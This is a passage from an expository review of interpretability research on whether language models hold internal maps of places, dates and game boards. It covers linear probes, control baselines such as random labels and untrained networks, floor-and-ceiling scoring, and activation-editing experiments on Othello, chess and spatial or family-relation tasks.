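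A language model's output is also much harder to check than an Othello model's. A program can list every legal move at each point in an Othello game and count the model's mistakes, but a sentence can continue correctly after the word "Lisbon" in countless ways, most of which have nothing to do with latitude. There is no equivalent of the legal-move rate, so matching misplaced cities against wrong outputs requires a separate task, such as asking which of two cities lies further north. The scores in the tables above don't measure how well Llama-2 would answer that question.

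For the same reason, the missing-country tests probably did not test inputs unfamiliar to Llama-2. The countries were left out of the probe's training data, but Llama-2's own training data presumably included text about all of them.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided these problems by training small transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 cities, where the coordinates determine the right answer. The shape of a model's internal map depended on which task it learned. Models that learned several tasks at once developed similar maps, even when they had no task in common. Yet when Park trained the models further to add new cities, some tasks harmed both how well the cities fit into the map and how well the model generalised, even in models that had already learned all seven tasks.

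### How text produces a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation of why coordinates and dates are linearly decodable at all. They begin with how often two words appear near each other. For words that name points in space or time, they assume that

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*C*(distance between *i* and *j*)

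Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their individual frequencies, and *C* is a function of distance alone. Two years a decade apart should then occur together about equally often, relative to their individual frequencies, whichever century they are in.

From this they prove that in simple word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed vector based on such counts, each main direction of variation among the vectors is a sine or cosine wave of position if the words are evenly spaced. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the longest wave separates early from late, and shorter waves add detail. A linear probe can recover the year by adding up a few of these waves, and its error falls as it includes more. The vectors inside large language models have a closely matching shape.

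The months kept their circular arrangement even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words vary with the seasons and carry the same information. On this account, we should expect a decodable map from any model that has learned which words occur together, even if it has never worked out a distance or a route.

### Larger and newer models

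*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that the language models of the time encoded little more geography than Word2Vec, a simple word embedding, although larger models encoded more than smaller ones. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the largest of those models had 345 million parameters.

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested the sizes in between, using the same world places and about a dozen model families. *R*² rose consistently with model size, and even tiny models produced a recognisable map. Larger models have longer activation vectors, which might help a probe, but lengthening the vectors by repeating them didn't raise the scores.

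As models grew larger, errors shrank on every continent but became more unequally distributed between countries. The probes did better on countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of the training text, while a place's population made no difference. The average score can therefore rise even when a model has improved very little on some places, so it is a limited guide to accuracy for any particular city.

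Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, repeated the test on 17 models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. Latitude and longitude were decodable in all of them, with *R*² between about 0.43 and 0.68, and the scores dropped to near zero when the researchers shuffled the labels. Size had no visible effect, as the smallest model scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the largest 0.58 and 0.45. But they used only 45 cities, so each probe learned from about 36 examples, compared with tens of thousands in the earlier studies. The finding therefore extends well beyond Llama-2, but the sample is too small to overturn the earlier trend with size, and the scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

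Places and dates can sometimes be decoded without access to a model's activations. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that return a single vector for a text. They subtracted the vectors of examples at one end of a scale from those at the other, such as early speeches from late ones, and ranked all the texts along the resulting line. The rankings recovered much of the chronological and geographic order. *The Other Mind* (2025) studied years in ten models and found that early layers encode a year mainly by its size as a number, while deeper layers encode its distance from a reference date. A probe for dates may therefore decode different properties depending on the layer.

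The most direct test of how recent models handle unfamiliar places uses written descriptions instead of a probe score. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Without extra training, the first two matched the real descriptions less well than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and Gemma did only slightly better. The comparison slightly favours the random descriptions because they were written in the style of a listing.

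The researchers then trained the models on some parts of each city and withheld others. Models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions of the locations they had trained on. But in the withheld areas, they did worse than models that received each location as a continuous numerical code, in which nearby places have similar values.

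## How much a probe score shows against simple baselines

A high probe score shows that the activations hold enough information to predict the contents of a board square or the latitude of a city, but not where that information came from. The probe may have learned to produce the answer itself, or the answer may have been easy to guess from the input. Researchers check for both by comparing the score with baselines, such as the same probe's score on random labels, on a network with random weights, or on a simple description of the input.

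### Probes that memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of whether a probe has learned the answers itself. They studied probes that use the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word in a sentence to one of 45 parts of speech. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it fixed across sentences. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word from ELMo's activations and memorising its label.

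A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the nonlinear probe and 26.0 for the linear one, so the nonlinear probe's score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random labels to 80.6%, but lowered its score on the real task by only 0.1 points.

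Selectivity is a disputed way to judge probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look less selective than the methods it was compared with, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Random labels are easier to memorise when the activations identify each word clearly, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

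Probes for a changing state need a different control because whole board positions, unlike words, rarely recur after the opening. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested small networks that track a state, and made its control by shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with two possible states, control probes scored 50% and real ones at least 99.97%. On the hardest task, a transformer's real probe scored 93.8%, against about 18% for the controls.

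Probes on larger models can pass such tests too. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that combined activations from many points in the text predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions 88.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% when trained on random labels. A linear probe reached 31.9%, so a more complicated probe is sometimes worth the risk.

A probe's score might also reflect only how far along a sequence each state is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling labels only among states at the same point in a chain of reasoning. Its real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

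A test with random labels detects a probe that memorises, but not one that has learned a rule. A nonlinear probe that had learned to flip Othello discs would do well on real boards and badly on random labels, so it would pass the test with high selectivity.

### Untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo in which the layers that combine words into context had random weights. A linear probe still labelled 96.3% of the words correctly, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers, so most of the score evidently came from the words themselves.

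*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from a network with random weights, because an effect can look large next to chance but not next to such a network. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found brain regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The Othello and chess probes score well above the random-network baseline, but the checkers probe beats it by only about ten points.

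A random network can be too weak a baseline because it scrambles its input, and a probe may recover less from the scrambled version than one could read directly from the list of moves. The best linear probe on the random Othello network got about 73% of squares right, whereas predicting the board by assuming that discs never flip gets 80% right.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

*How High Is 0.6?*, by the independent researcher Pranjal Garg, proposes placing every probe score between two reference points. Suppose *T* is the fact to decode, *I* is the full input and *O* is a simpler description of that input. The floor is the best score anyone could get from *O* alone, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could get from *I*. When the score is *R*², the definitions are

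floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

Each fraction is the share of the variation in *T* that remains unexplained. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

*U* = (*R*² of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

*U* is 0 when the probe does no better than the simple description, and 1 when it does as well as the input allows. It is negative when the probe does worse than the simple description. In principle *U* can't exceed 1, because the network computes its activations from the input. For categorical facts, such as the contents of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of *R*².

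How much a probe score shows depends on what *O* includes. For Othello, Garg tried three descriptions. Each added to the one before, and none simulated flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The table gives the share of headroom each probe recovered.

| Information in the floor | Floor | Linear, black/white (accuracy 0.74) | Nonlinear, black/white (0.89) | Linear, mine/theirs (0.99) |
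|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also the last few moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Also who played on each square, and when | 0.80–0.81 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The bottom row is the most informative because its floor is in effect the board without flips. The linear black/white probe scores below that floor, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine/theirs probe, whose accuracy was 0.986 before rounding, recovers about 0.93 of what the flips add, calculated as (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81). Using Garg's unrounded floor gives 0.92.

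The nonlinear probe's score of 0.45 is probably too low, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues used far more data and got 98.3% of squares right, which would give a score of about 0.91 with the same floor.

Many squares on a chessboard are empty or still hold their original piece, and these easy squares might inflate a probe's score. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) left those squares out. The linear probe's F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrongly reported pieces, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

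### From squares to boards

Per-square scores also make a decoded board sound more accurate than it is. An error rate of 1.7% per square means an average of about 1.1 wrong squares per board (64 × 0.017). If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of a fully correct board would be about one in three (0.983⁶⁴). The table shows these calculations for other probes.

| Probe | Error per square | Wrong squares per board | Fully correct boards, if errors were independent |
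|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games, nonlinear | 9.4% | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Othello, synthetic games, nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Othello, synthetic games, linear mine/theirs | 0.4% | 0.3 | 77% |
| Chess, eight-layer model | 0.9% | 0.6 | 56% |
| Checkers, human games (32 squares) | 13.4% | 4.3 | 1% |

The assumption that errors are independent is only illustrative. A single missed move can leave a whole line of discs the wrong colour, and long games produce more errors than short ones. Clustered errors like these would leave more boards fully correct than independent errors would. With an average error of 1.7%, the share of fully correct boards could be anywhere from zero to 98.3%, so researchers should report it directly.

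A few wrong squares can change which moves appear legal. After f5 and d6, a board that leaves out the flips has 62 of 64 squares right (97%), yet three of the four moves that are legal for Black on that board are illegal in the real position. But whether any one move is legal depends on only a few squares. The championship model's probe gets six squares wrong on an average board, yet only about 5% of the model's top moves are illegal. A better measure for predicting moves would count errors only on the squares that determine whether the model's chosen move is legal.

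### What names give away

For places and dates, Garg's simple baseline used the spelling of the name, as counts of short letter sequences. Some names contain a US state or a New York borough, so their spelling can reveal a lot about location.

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Share recovered, Llama-2 7B | Share recovered, Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
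| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For world and US places together, the probes recovered between 63% and 77% of the headroom, so spelling can't account for those results. For New York, the 70B model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's margin of error, 0.29 to 0.37, and the 7B model's 0.22 is below it. The larger model might have a better map of the city, or it might use borough names and street numbers better. A score that depends on such cues shouldn't carry over to places whose names lack them.

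Probes with the same raw score can improve on a simple baseline by quite different amounts. The 7B model's probes had an *R*² of 0.79 both for historical figures and for songs, films and books. But dates are much easier to predict from names for historical figures, so the probe closed 46% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for them, and 75% for the works.

These shares are approximate. Garg couldn't calculate a ceiling for real places and set it to 1, which makes the shares too low. A better method of predicting locations from spelling would raise the floor and lower the shares. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a cruder rule in one test, requiring a probe to beat a word-frequency classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

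Spelling is also a fairly weak baseline. Barenholtz used simple word embeddings, which don't require running the name through a network. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places worldwide and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Vectors for each place's or person's Wikipedia article reached 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, and 0.80 for year of death. On the same names, Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 for latitude, 0.90 for longitude and 0.82 for year of death.

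Llama-2-7B closes about half the gap between the article vectors' score and a perfect score of 1 for places, and about a tenth of it for dates. The comparison slightly favours the article vectors, because they come with the right place or person already identified, whereas Llama-2 has to infer which one a name refers to. Half of Llama-2's predictions were within 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. Llama-2 has clearly learned more about places than how their names are spelled, but much of the information the probe uses could be a record of which words appear together.

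### When the inputs change

Garg's experiment most relevant to robustness uses a statistical task whose floor and ceiling he could calculate exactly. Small transformers receive the results of 32 studies of the same effect and have to predict the overall effect. Each result consists of an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², the noise from measuring a limited sample. The true effect also varies from study to study by an amount τ², which is not in the input, so the model has to infer it from the scatter of the estimates.

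The best weight for each study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), where σᵢ² is the study's sampling variance and τ² is the variance between studies, so noisy studies count for less. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight, which depends on τ². The floor is how well the sampling variances alone can predict that logarithm. He then tested the models on much noisier studies, in which sampling noise typically made up 71% of a study's total variance instead of 31%. The table gives the results for the largest model.

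| | Familiar inputs | Noisier inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe *R*² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Prediction error, as a multiple of the optimum | 1.03 | 2.08 |

The noisier studies contain less information about τ², so even a perfect reading of them could score only 0.47. The model still recovered about four-fifths of what was available. Without accounting for this ceiling, the raw score would misleadingly suggest that the representation had deteriorated, and so would the probe's lead over the floor, which halved from 0.63 to 0.31.

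Its predictions nevertheless became much worse. In the four larger of Garg's five model sizes, the mean squared error rose 12- to 15-fold. Part of that rise was unavoidable, since the optimal predictor's error also rose about sixfold, judging by the figures. But the models' errors also went from within 3% of the optimal predictor's to between 2.1 and 2.6 times as large. Some of this gap may have been unavoidable too, because the optimal predictor knows the true τ², and Garg didn't calculate the best possible error without that knowledge.

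This is discouraging for forecasting behaviour from probes, because the share of headroom recovered stayed near 0.8 while the error relative to the optimum doubled. The raw score did fall, but it would also have fallen for a model that handled the noisier studies perfectly. Perhaps the activations still carried the information and the model combined it in a way that suited only the familiar studies, but the experiment doesn't test this.

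The results are slightly more encouraging for comparisons between models. On familiar inputs, all five sizes had errors within about 5% of the optimum, so their behaviour hardly distinguished them. The probe scores did distinguish the smallest model, which had an *R*² of 0.28, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for the others. On the noisier inputs, the smallest model also had by far the largest error, at about five times the optimum. However, it is a single outlier, and its results varied widely between training runs. Its small size could also explain both the low probe score and the large error.

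### Information that a model encodes but doesn't need

Even a probe that recovers all the headroom doesn't show that the network relies on what the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense.

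In one type of network, the probe identified tense correctly 82.8% of the time after this training and 82.9% of the time after training on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Guessing would score 50%. The results were similar when the probe identified whether the subject was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

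They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. The effect was weaker in networks with fewer units, so a network may keep irrelevant information partly because it has the capacity to.

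The board is relevant to the task because it determines which moves are legal, but a network could still encode a square that has no effect on its next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) distinguishes three reasons training might produce such a feature. The feature may help predict the next token directly, be stored for later predictions, or arise because the network applies the same weights at every point in the sequence. In the second case, for example, the network could encode a corner disc that matters only 20 moves later.

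Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a network can't use information it doesn't contain. That holds only if the probe tests for the right feature, and the linear black/white probes on Othello-GPT tested for the wrong one.

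## Interventions that change the represented state

To test whether a network uses the board state that a probe decodes, researchers edit the network's activations during a run to represent a different board. They then check whether the predicted moves change to match the new board.

The position after f5 and d6 shows what a successful edit would do. Black's legal moves are c3, c4, c5, c6 and c7. If the disc on d5 were black instead of white, c5 and c6 would become illegal, because d5 is the only disc they trap. The moves d3 and d7 would become legal, because they would trap the white discs on d4 and d6 respectively against d5, and the other three moves would stay legal. If the network computes its predictions from an internal board, editing d5 on that board should replace c5 and c6 with d3 and d7 in its predictions, even though the transcript is still f5, d6.

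### Flipping one disc inside the network

Li and colleagues made edits of this kind to the Othello-GPT model trained on random games, using their nonlinear probes as a guide. For each edit, they chose a partial game, a square and a new state for that square, and then took these steps:

1. They ran the network up to a chosen layer and took the activation vector *x* at the latest move.
2. They gave *x* to the probe and calculated a loss *L*, which measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board.
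3. They changed the vector by gradient descent, *x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, where α sets the size of each step, until the probe reported the new state. Training a probe adjusts the probe's weights to fit the activations, but here the probe stayed fixed and the activations changed.
4. They put the edited vector back, ran the next layer and repeated the edit on its output, continuing to the last layer.

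Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit in later layers because each layer also uses the vectors for earlier moves, which still encode the original board. In one example, they flipped the colour of c4 at the fifth layer, and the probe read the original colour again one layer later. The new colour persisted only after they edited later layers too.

Editing worked best from the fourth layer onwards. Starting earlier disturbed layers that did not yet represent the board reliably. Starting very late changed the probe's reading but left too few layers to compute the new moves.

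To score an edit, they counted the *N* legal moves on the edited board and took the model's *N* most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves on this list plus the number of legal moves missing from it. In the example above, *N* is 5. If the edit had no effect, the list would still contain c5 and c6 and would lack d3 and d7, so the error would be 4.

The table gives the average errors, together with those from simpler edits by Nanda and colleagues.

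| Edit | Error without edit | Error with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 1,000 reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, 1,000 unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Adding a vector to change a disc's colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding a vector to erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Subtracting a "flipped" vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

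Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. An average error of 0.12 therefore means at most 6 boards in 100 had any mistake.

The edits in Li and colleagues' test changed the legality of only 2.12 squares on average. One wrong disc can therefore leave many of the model's moves legal, which helps explain why, in ordinary games, its top move is rarely illegal even when the board is misread.

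The same technique can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the model's top move fell. For the model trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it were predicting good moves as well as legal ones. The method can miss squares that matter when a move traps discs along two lines, because breaking one line leaves the move legal and so neither line appears to matter.

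### Boards that no game can reach

The edited board in the example can't occur in a real game, because White has at least three discs after the first two moves and flipping d5 leaves White with two. Li and colleagues' second set consists of such unreachable boards, and the model's predictions on them matched the rules almost perfectly.

The Othello edits provide their strongest evidence for robustness when they produce boards that no training game contained. The model can't have memorised which moves follow these boards, so its later layers must compute legal moves from whatever board they receive.

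The test covers only part of what the model has to do on an unfamiliar input. The network computes an ordinary board from a sequence of legal moves, and the researchers then create the unusual board by overwriting one square with the intended answer. The result is evidence about how the network uses a board, but not about whether it would compute the right board from an unfamiliar sequence of moves, so a model that lost track of the discs in every unusual opening could still get a perfect score.

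The unreachable boards are also less unusual than Li and colleagues suggest in describing them as far from anything in the training data. Each differs by one square from a board that the model had just computed from legal moves. A move's legality depends only on the lines through its square, and every line on an unreachable board may have appeared in training. In the example, column d holds a white, a black and a white disc in a row, which is common in real games. A network that had learned a separate rule for each local pattern would pass the test as easily as one that had learned the general rule.

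The error was no higher on unreachable boards than on reachable ones, which suggests that unreachability alone doesn't make a board difficult. The test shows that the model can handle new combinations of mostly familiar patterns, but not how it would perform on a board with many discs changed at once.

### One direction for each square

Gradient descent can change all 512 activations in any way that satisfies the probe, so it may succeed by making odd changes that have little to do with how the network normally represents a disc. Nanda and colleagues used a much more restricted edit. They took the direction that their linear probe uses for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on a given square and added a multiple of it to the activations at every layer:

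*x*′ = *x* + α*p*

Here *p* is the direction and α sets the strength of the edit. This edit worked as well as gradient descent for changing colours and better for erasing discs, where gradient descent left an average error of 0.11. On 1,000 positions from late in the game, when the model often seems to compute its moves before it finishes computing the board state, the error was still only 0.112.

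They also tested the direction that marks a disc as flipped by the latest move. They subtracted this direction for a disc that had just flipped, to see whether the model would predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. The error fell by about 70%, a weaker effect than editing the colour directly. The model therefore seems to rely only partly on its record of recent flips to work out the colours.

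The success of a fixed direction also indicates that the later layers combine the edited square with the rest of the board. The same change to d5 makes different moves legal in different positions, and in some positions it makes none legal. If the edit worked by directly promoting the same moves every time, such as d3 and d7, it could not produce the right list of legal moves across 1,000 positions.

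Models with similar probe scores can use the board very differently. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board represented in their smaller Othello models, the one-layer model did not respond, although its board was about as decodable as the first-layer board of the deeper models. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer responded about as well as the full-sized one. The architecture probably explains much of the difference. In a one-layer model, the activations after that layer go straight to the final prediction step, so no further layer can turn a board into legal moves.

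### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen tested whether such edits work on a model trained on human games, because earlier attempts on the championship version of Othello-GPT had worked poorly. He found a piece that his chess model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the transcript unchanged. He then sampled five moves from the model in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

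| Model | Legal with the piece deleted | Legal on the real board |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |

Without the edit, most of the model's moves were illegal on the altered board, usually because it moved the missing piece. An edit could therefore produce most of the improvement just by stopping the model from moving that piece, without changing the board it represents.

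The last column is evidence against this explanation. The edited 16-layer model's moves were legal more often on the altered board than on the real one, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only because the piece was gone. In Karvonen's example, a queen moves from d3 to c2, the square the pawn had occupied. A model that had only stopped moving the pawn would not be expected to treat c2 as empty.

However, the edit also blurred the rest of the represented position, since a probe read the other pawns less distinctly afterwards. About 8% of the 16-layer model's moves after the edit were illegal even on the altered board, compared with 0.1% on the real board without an edit. Some of these illegal moves may come from the damage, so the 92% legal-move rate is a poor estimate of how reliably the model uses a board it has computed itself.

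### Activations that no input produces

An edit can also change the output in the expected way without showing how the network normally works. Suppose a network has two activations, *a* and *b*. On every real input, *a* is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, while *b* is always 0. The later layers depend on *b* but not on *a*. A probe that reads *a* + *b* is right every time.

Suppose a researcher edits a "theirs" disc along the probe's direction until the probe reads "mine". The edit adds 1 to both activations, so *a* becomes 0 and *b* becomes 1. The output changes because *b* has changed. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses its representation of the disc, because on real inputs *b* never varies and so never changes the output.

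A network's layers compute an output for any vector they receive, including vectors that no input would produce. The Othello edits create unusual states in which the edited vector represents a disc as black while the vectors for earlier moves still imply that it is white. The researchers have to repeat the edit in successive layers to maintain this contradiction.

This problem is less serious when the intervention has a more specific effect. An unused route might happen to push the output in roughly the right direction, but it is very unlikely to produce the exact list of legal moves on hundreds of different boards, so the Othello results are hard to dismiss in this way. An edit that makes one word more likely, or lowers accuracy, is much easier to explain as an accident or as damage.

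A single failed edit is weak evidence that a representation has no effect on the model's output. The network might restore the original state from its record of earlier moves, as Othello-GPT did after the edit to c4, or the edit might be too weak or come too late.

### Moving cities and objects

A language model's output can't be checked against a list of legal moves, so researchers have had to use less specific measures. Chen and colleagues edited the represented locations of cities in two models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, each with fewer than two billion parameters. They used gradient descent to make a probe's estimate of a city's coordinates more or less accurate.

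In their first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving the coordinates in an earlier layer towards the true location raised the classifier's accuracy, moving them away lowered it, and random changes made no difference. They also gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. This classifier is another probe, so the experiment shows that the edit reaches the last layer, but not that it affects what the model writes.

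Their second experiment used GPT-Neo's own output. They gave the model a city's name followed by the words "is located in the country of", edited the name's activations at the twelfth layer, and checked the next word. Moving the coordinates towards their true values raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was tiny because the model was already near its best possible performance, and they take the large drop as evidence that it uses spatial information. But the two edits may not have been of similar size. Both ran for 80 steps, but moving towards the true coordinates stops having an effect once the probe's output is correct, while moving away can continue much further. An edit that takes the activations far outside their normal range could ruin the answer whatever information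 it targets. It would have been much stronger evidence if changing Tokyo's represented location to Buenos Aires had made GPT-Neo write "Argentina".

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) did something closer to steering an output towards a chosen alternative. They gave a three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for six spatial relations. They then asked the model where the object was and added one of these directions at the last token, just before it answered. They counted a success when the answer contained the word for the relation whose direction they had added.

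| Direction added | Success in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

The overall success rate was 74.3%, and "behind" did worst. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but that can't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word. The model also may not treat the two as opposites. The researchers expected opposite relations to point in opposite directions. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, left and right scored 0.96 in the deepest layer tested, but in front and behind scored only 0.11. In front and behind looked like opposites only after the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions.

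Even the perfect scores are ambiguous, because adding a direction for "above" immediately before the model answers might only make the word "above" more likely, without changing where the model represents the cup. A question whose answer is a different word, such as which of the two objects is lower, would help to separate these explanations. Othello edits pass an equivalent test, because the edit changes the model's representation of a disc and the score depends on moves to other squares.

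### Edits made from a model's own activations

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families, with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of relational problem. Each problem states two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asks about one of them or about a relationship they imply. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The main experiments used neither a probe nor vectors constructed from one.

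One study edited a model's activations by recording them on two prompts and combining the recordings into a "mosaic". It then held the mosaic fixed while asking the model questions. The model's own answers, over 50 trials per condition, showed which relationships the mosaic contained.

In the first experiment, the second prompt described another family, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. The researchers replaced the activations for the first mention of Beth with those for Eve. The model then answered that Eve's mother was Alice, that her daughter was Carol, and that Carol was Alice's granddaughter. If it had stored "has mother Daisy" as a fact attached to Eve, it would have named Daisy as her mother. Instead, Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, which suggests that the model represents the structure of the family separately from the names.

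They then calculated the difference between the activations for one name in two roles. Adding this difference to the activations for one person in an unrelated family, and subtracting it from those for another, made the models answer as if the two had swapped places. This worked in most of the problem types and models. As with the directions for Othello squares, one vector had the right effect in many contexts. The answers it changed were names and relationships that depended on the rest of the prompt.

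Another experiment tested whether the models keep a map in which everyone has a position relative to everyone else. The researchers used two prompts in which Carol is Beth's daughter. Beth is Alice's daughter in the first prompt and Alice's mother in the second. They copied the activations for the statement about Carol, including those for Carol herself, from the second prompt into the first. If Carol's activations held her position in the whole family, the models should then have answered that she was Alice's sister, as in the second prompt. But they usually answered that she was Alice's granddaughter, as in the first. The models seem to store each stated link and combine the links only when a question requires it, although some answers, mainly about families, shifted towards the second prompt.

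If a model computes a relationship only when asked about it, a probe may not be able to decode that relationship beforehand. For example, a probe for Carol's relationship to Alice might score poorly while the model is reading the statements, even if the model later answers correctly. A low probe score can therefore underestimate what the model can do.

In the last experiment, Qin and colleagues changed a small set of the stored values the model uses to retrieve a name from a role. Afterwards the model still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, but it contradicted this by giving Beth's mother as Daisy. The model must use partly separate stored information to answer the two questions, so decoding a relationship correctly in one direction doesn't guarantee a correct answer in the other.

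Most of these edits use activations from real prompts, so the activations are less likely to be very unnatural. However, the model would not have combined them in this way by itself, and the false memory shows how incoherent such a combination can be.

### What an intervention has to show

Philosophers disagree about how much these experiments establish. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it unites many descriptions of a thing in one internal feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features into facts and updates them as the world changes. It has principled understanding when it finds a compact rule behind many facts. They take the Othello results as a sign of state-of-the-world understanding.

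Interventions are central to Beckmann and Queloz's case. One of their main examples is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when a text or image is about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature does not just correlate with the bridge but is a "causal lever" that the system uses.

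In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams asks for more than evidence that a network's later processing depends on an internal structure. He also asks whether the network succeeds at its task because that structure matches a particular part of the world. For example, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if those patterns affect the frog's behaviour, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how it catches flies.

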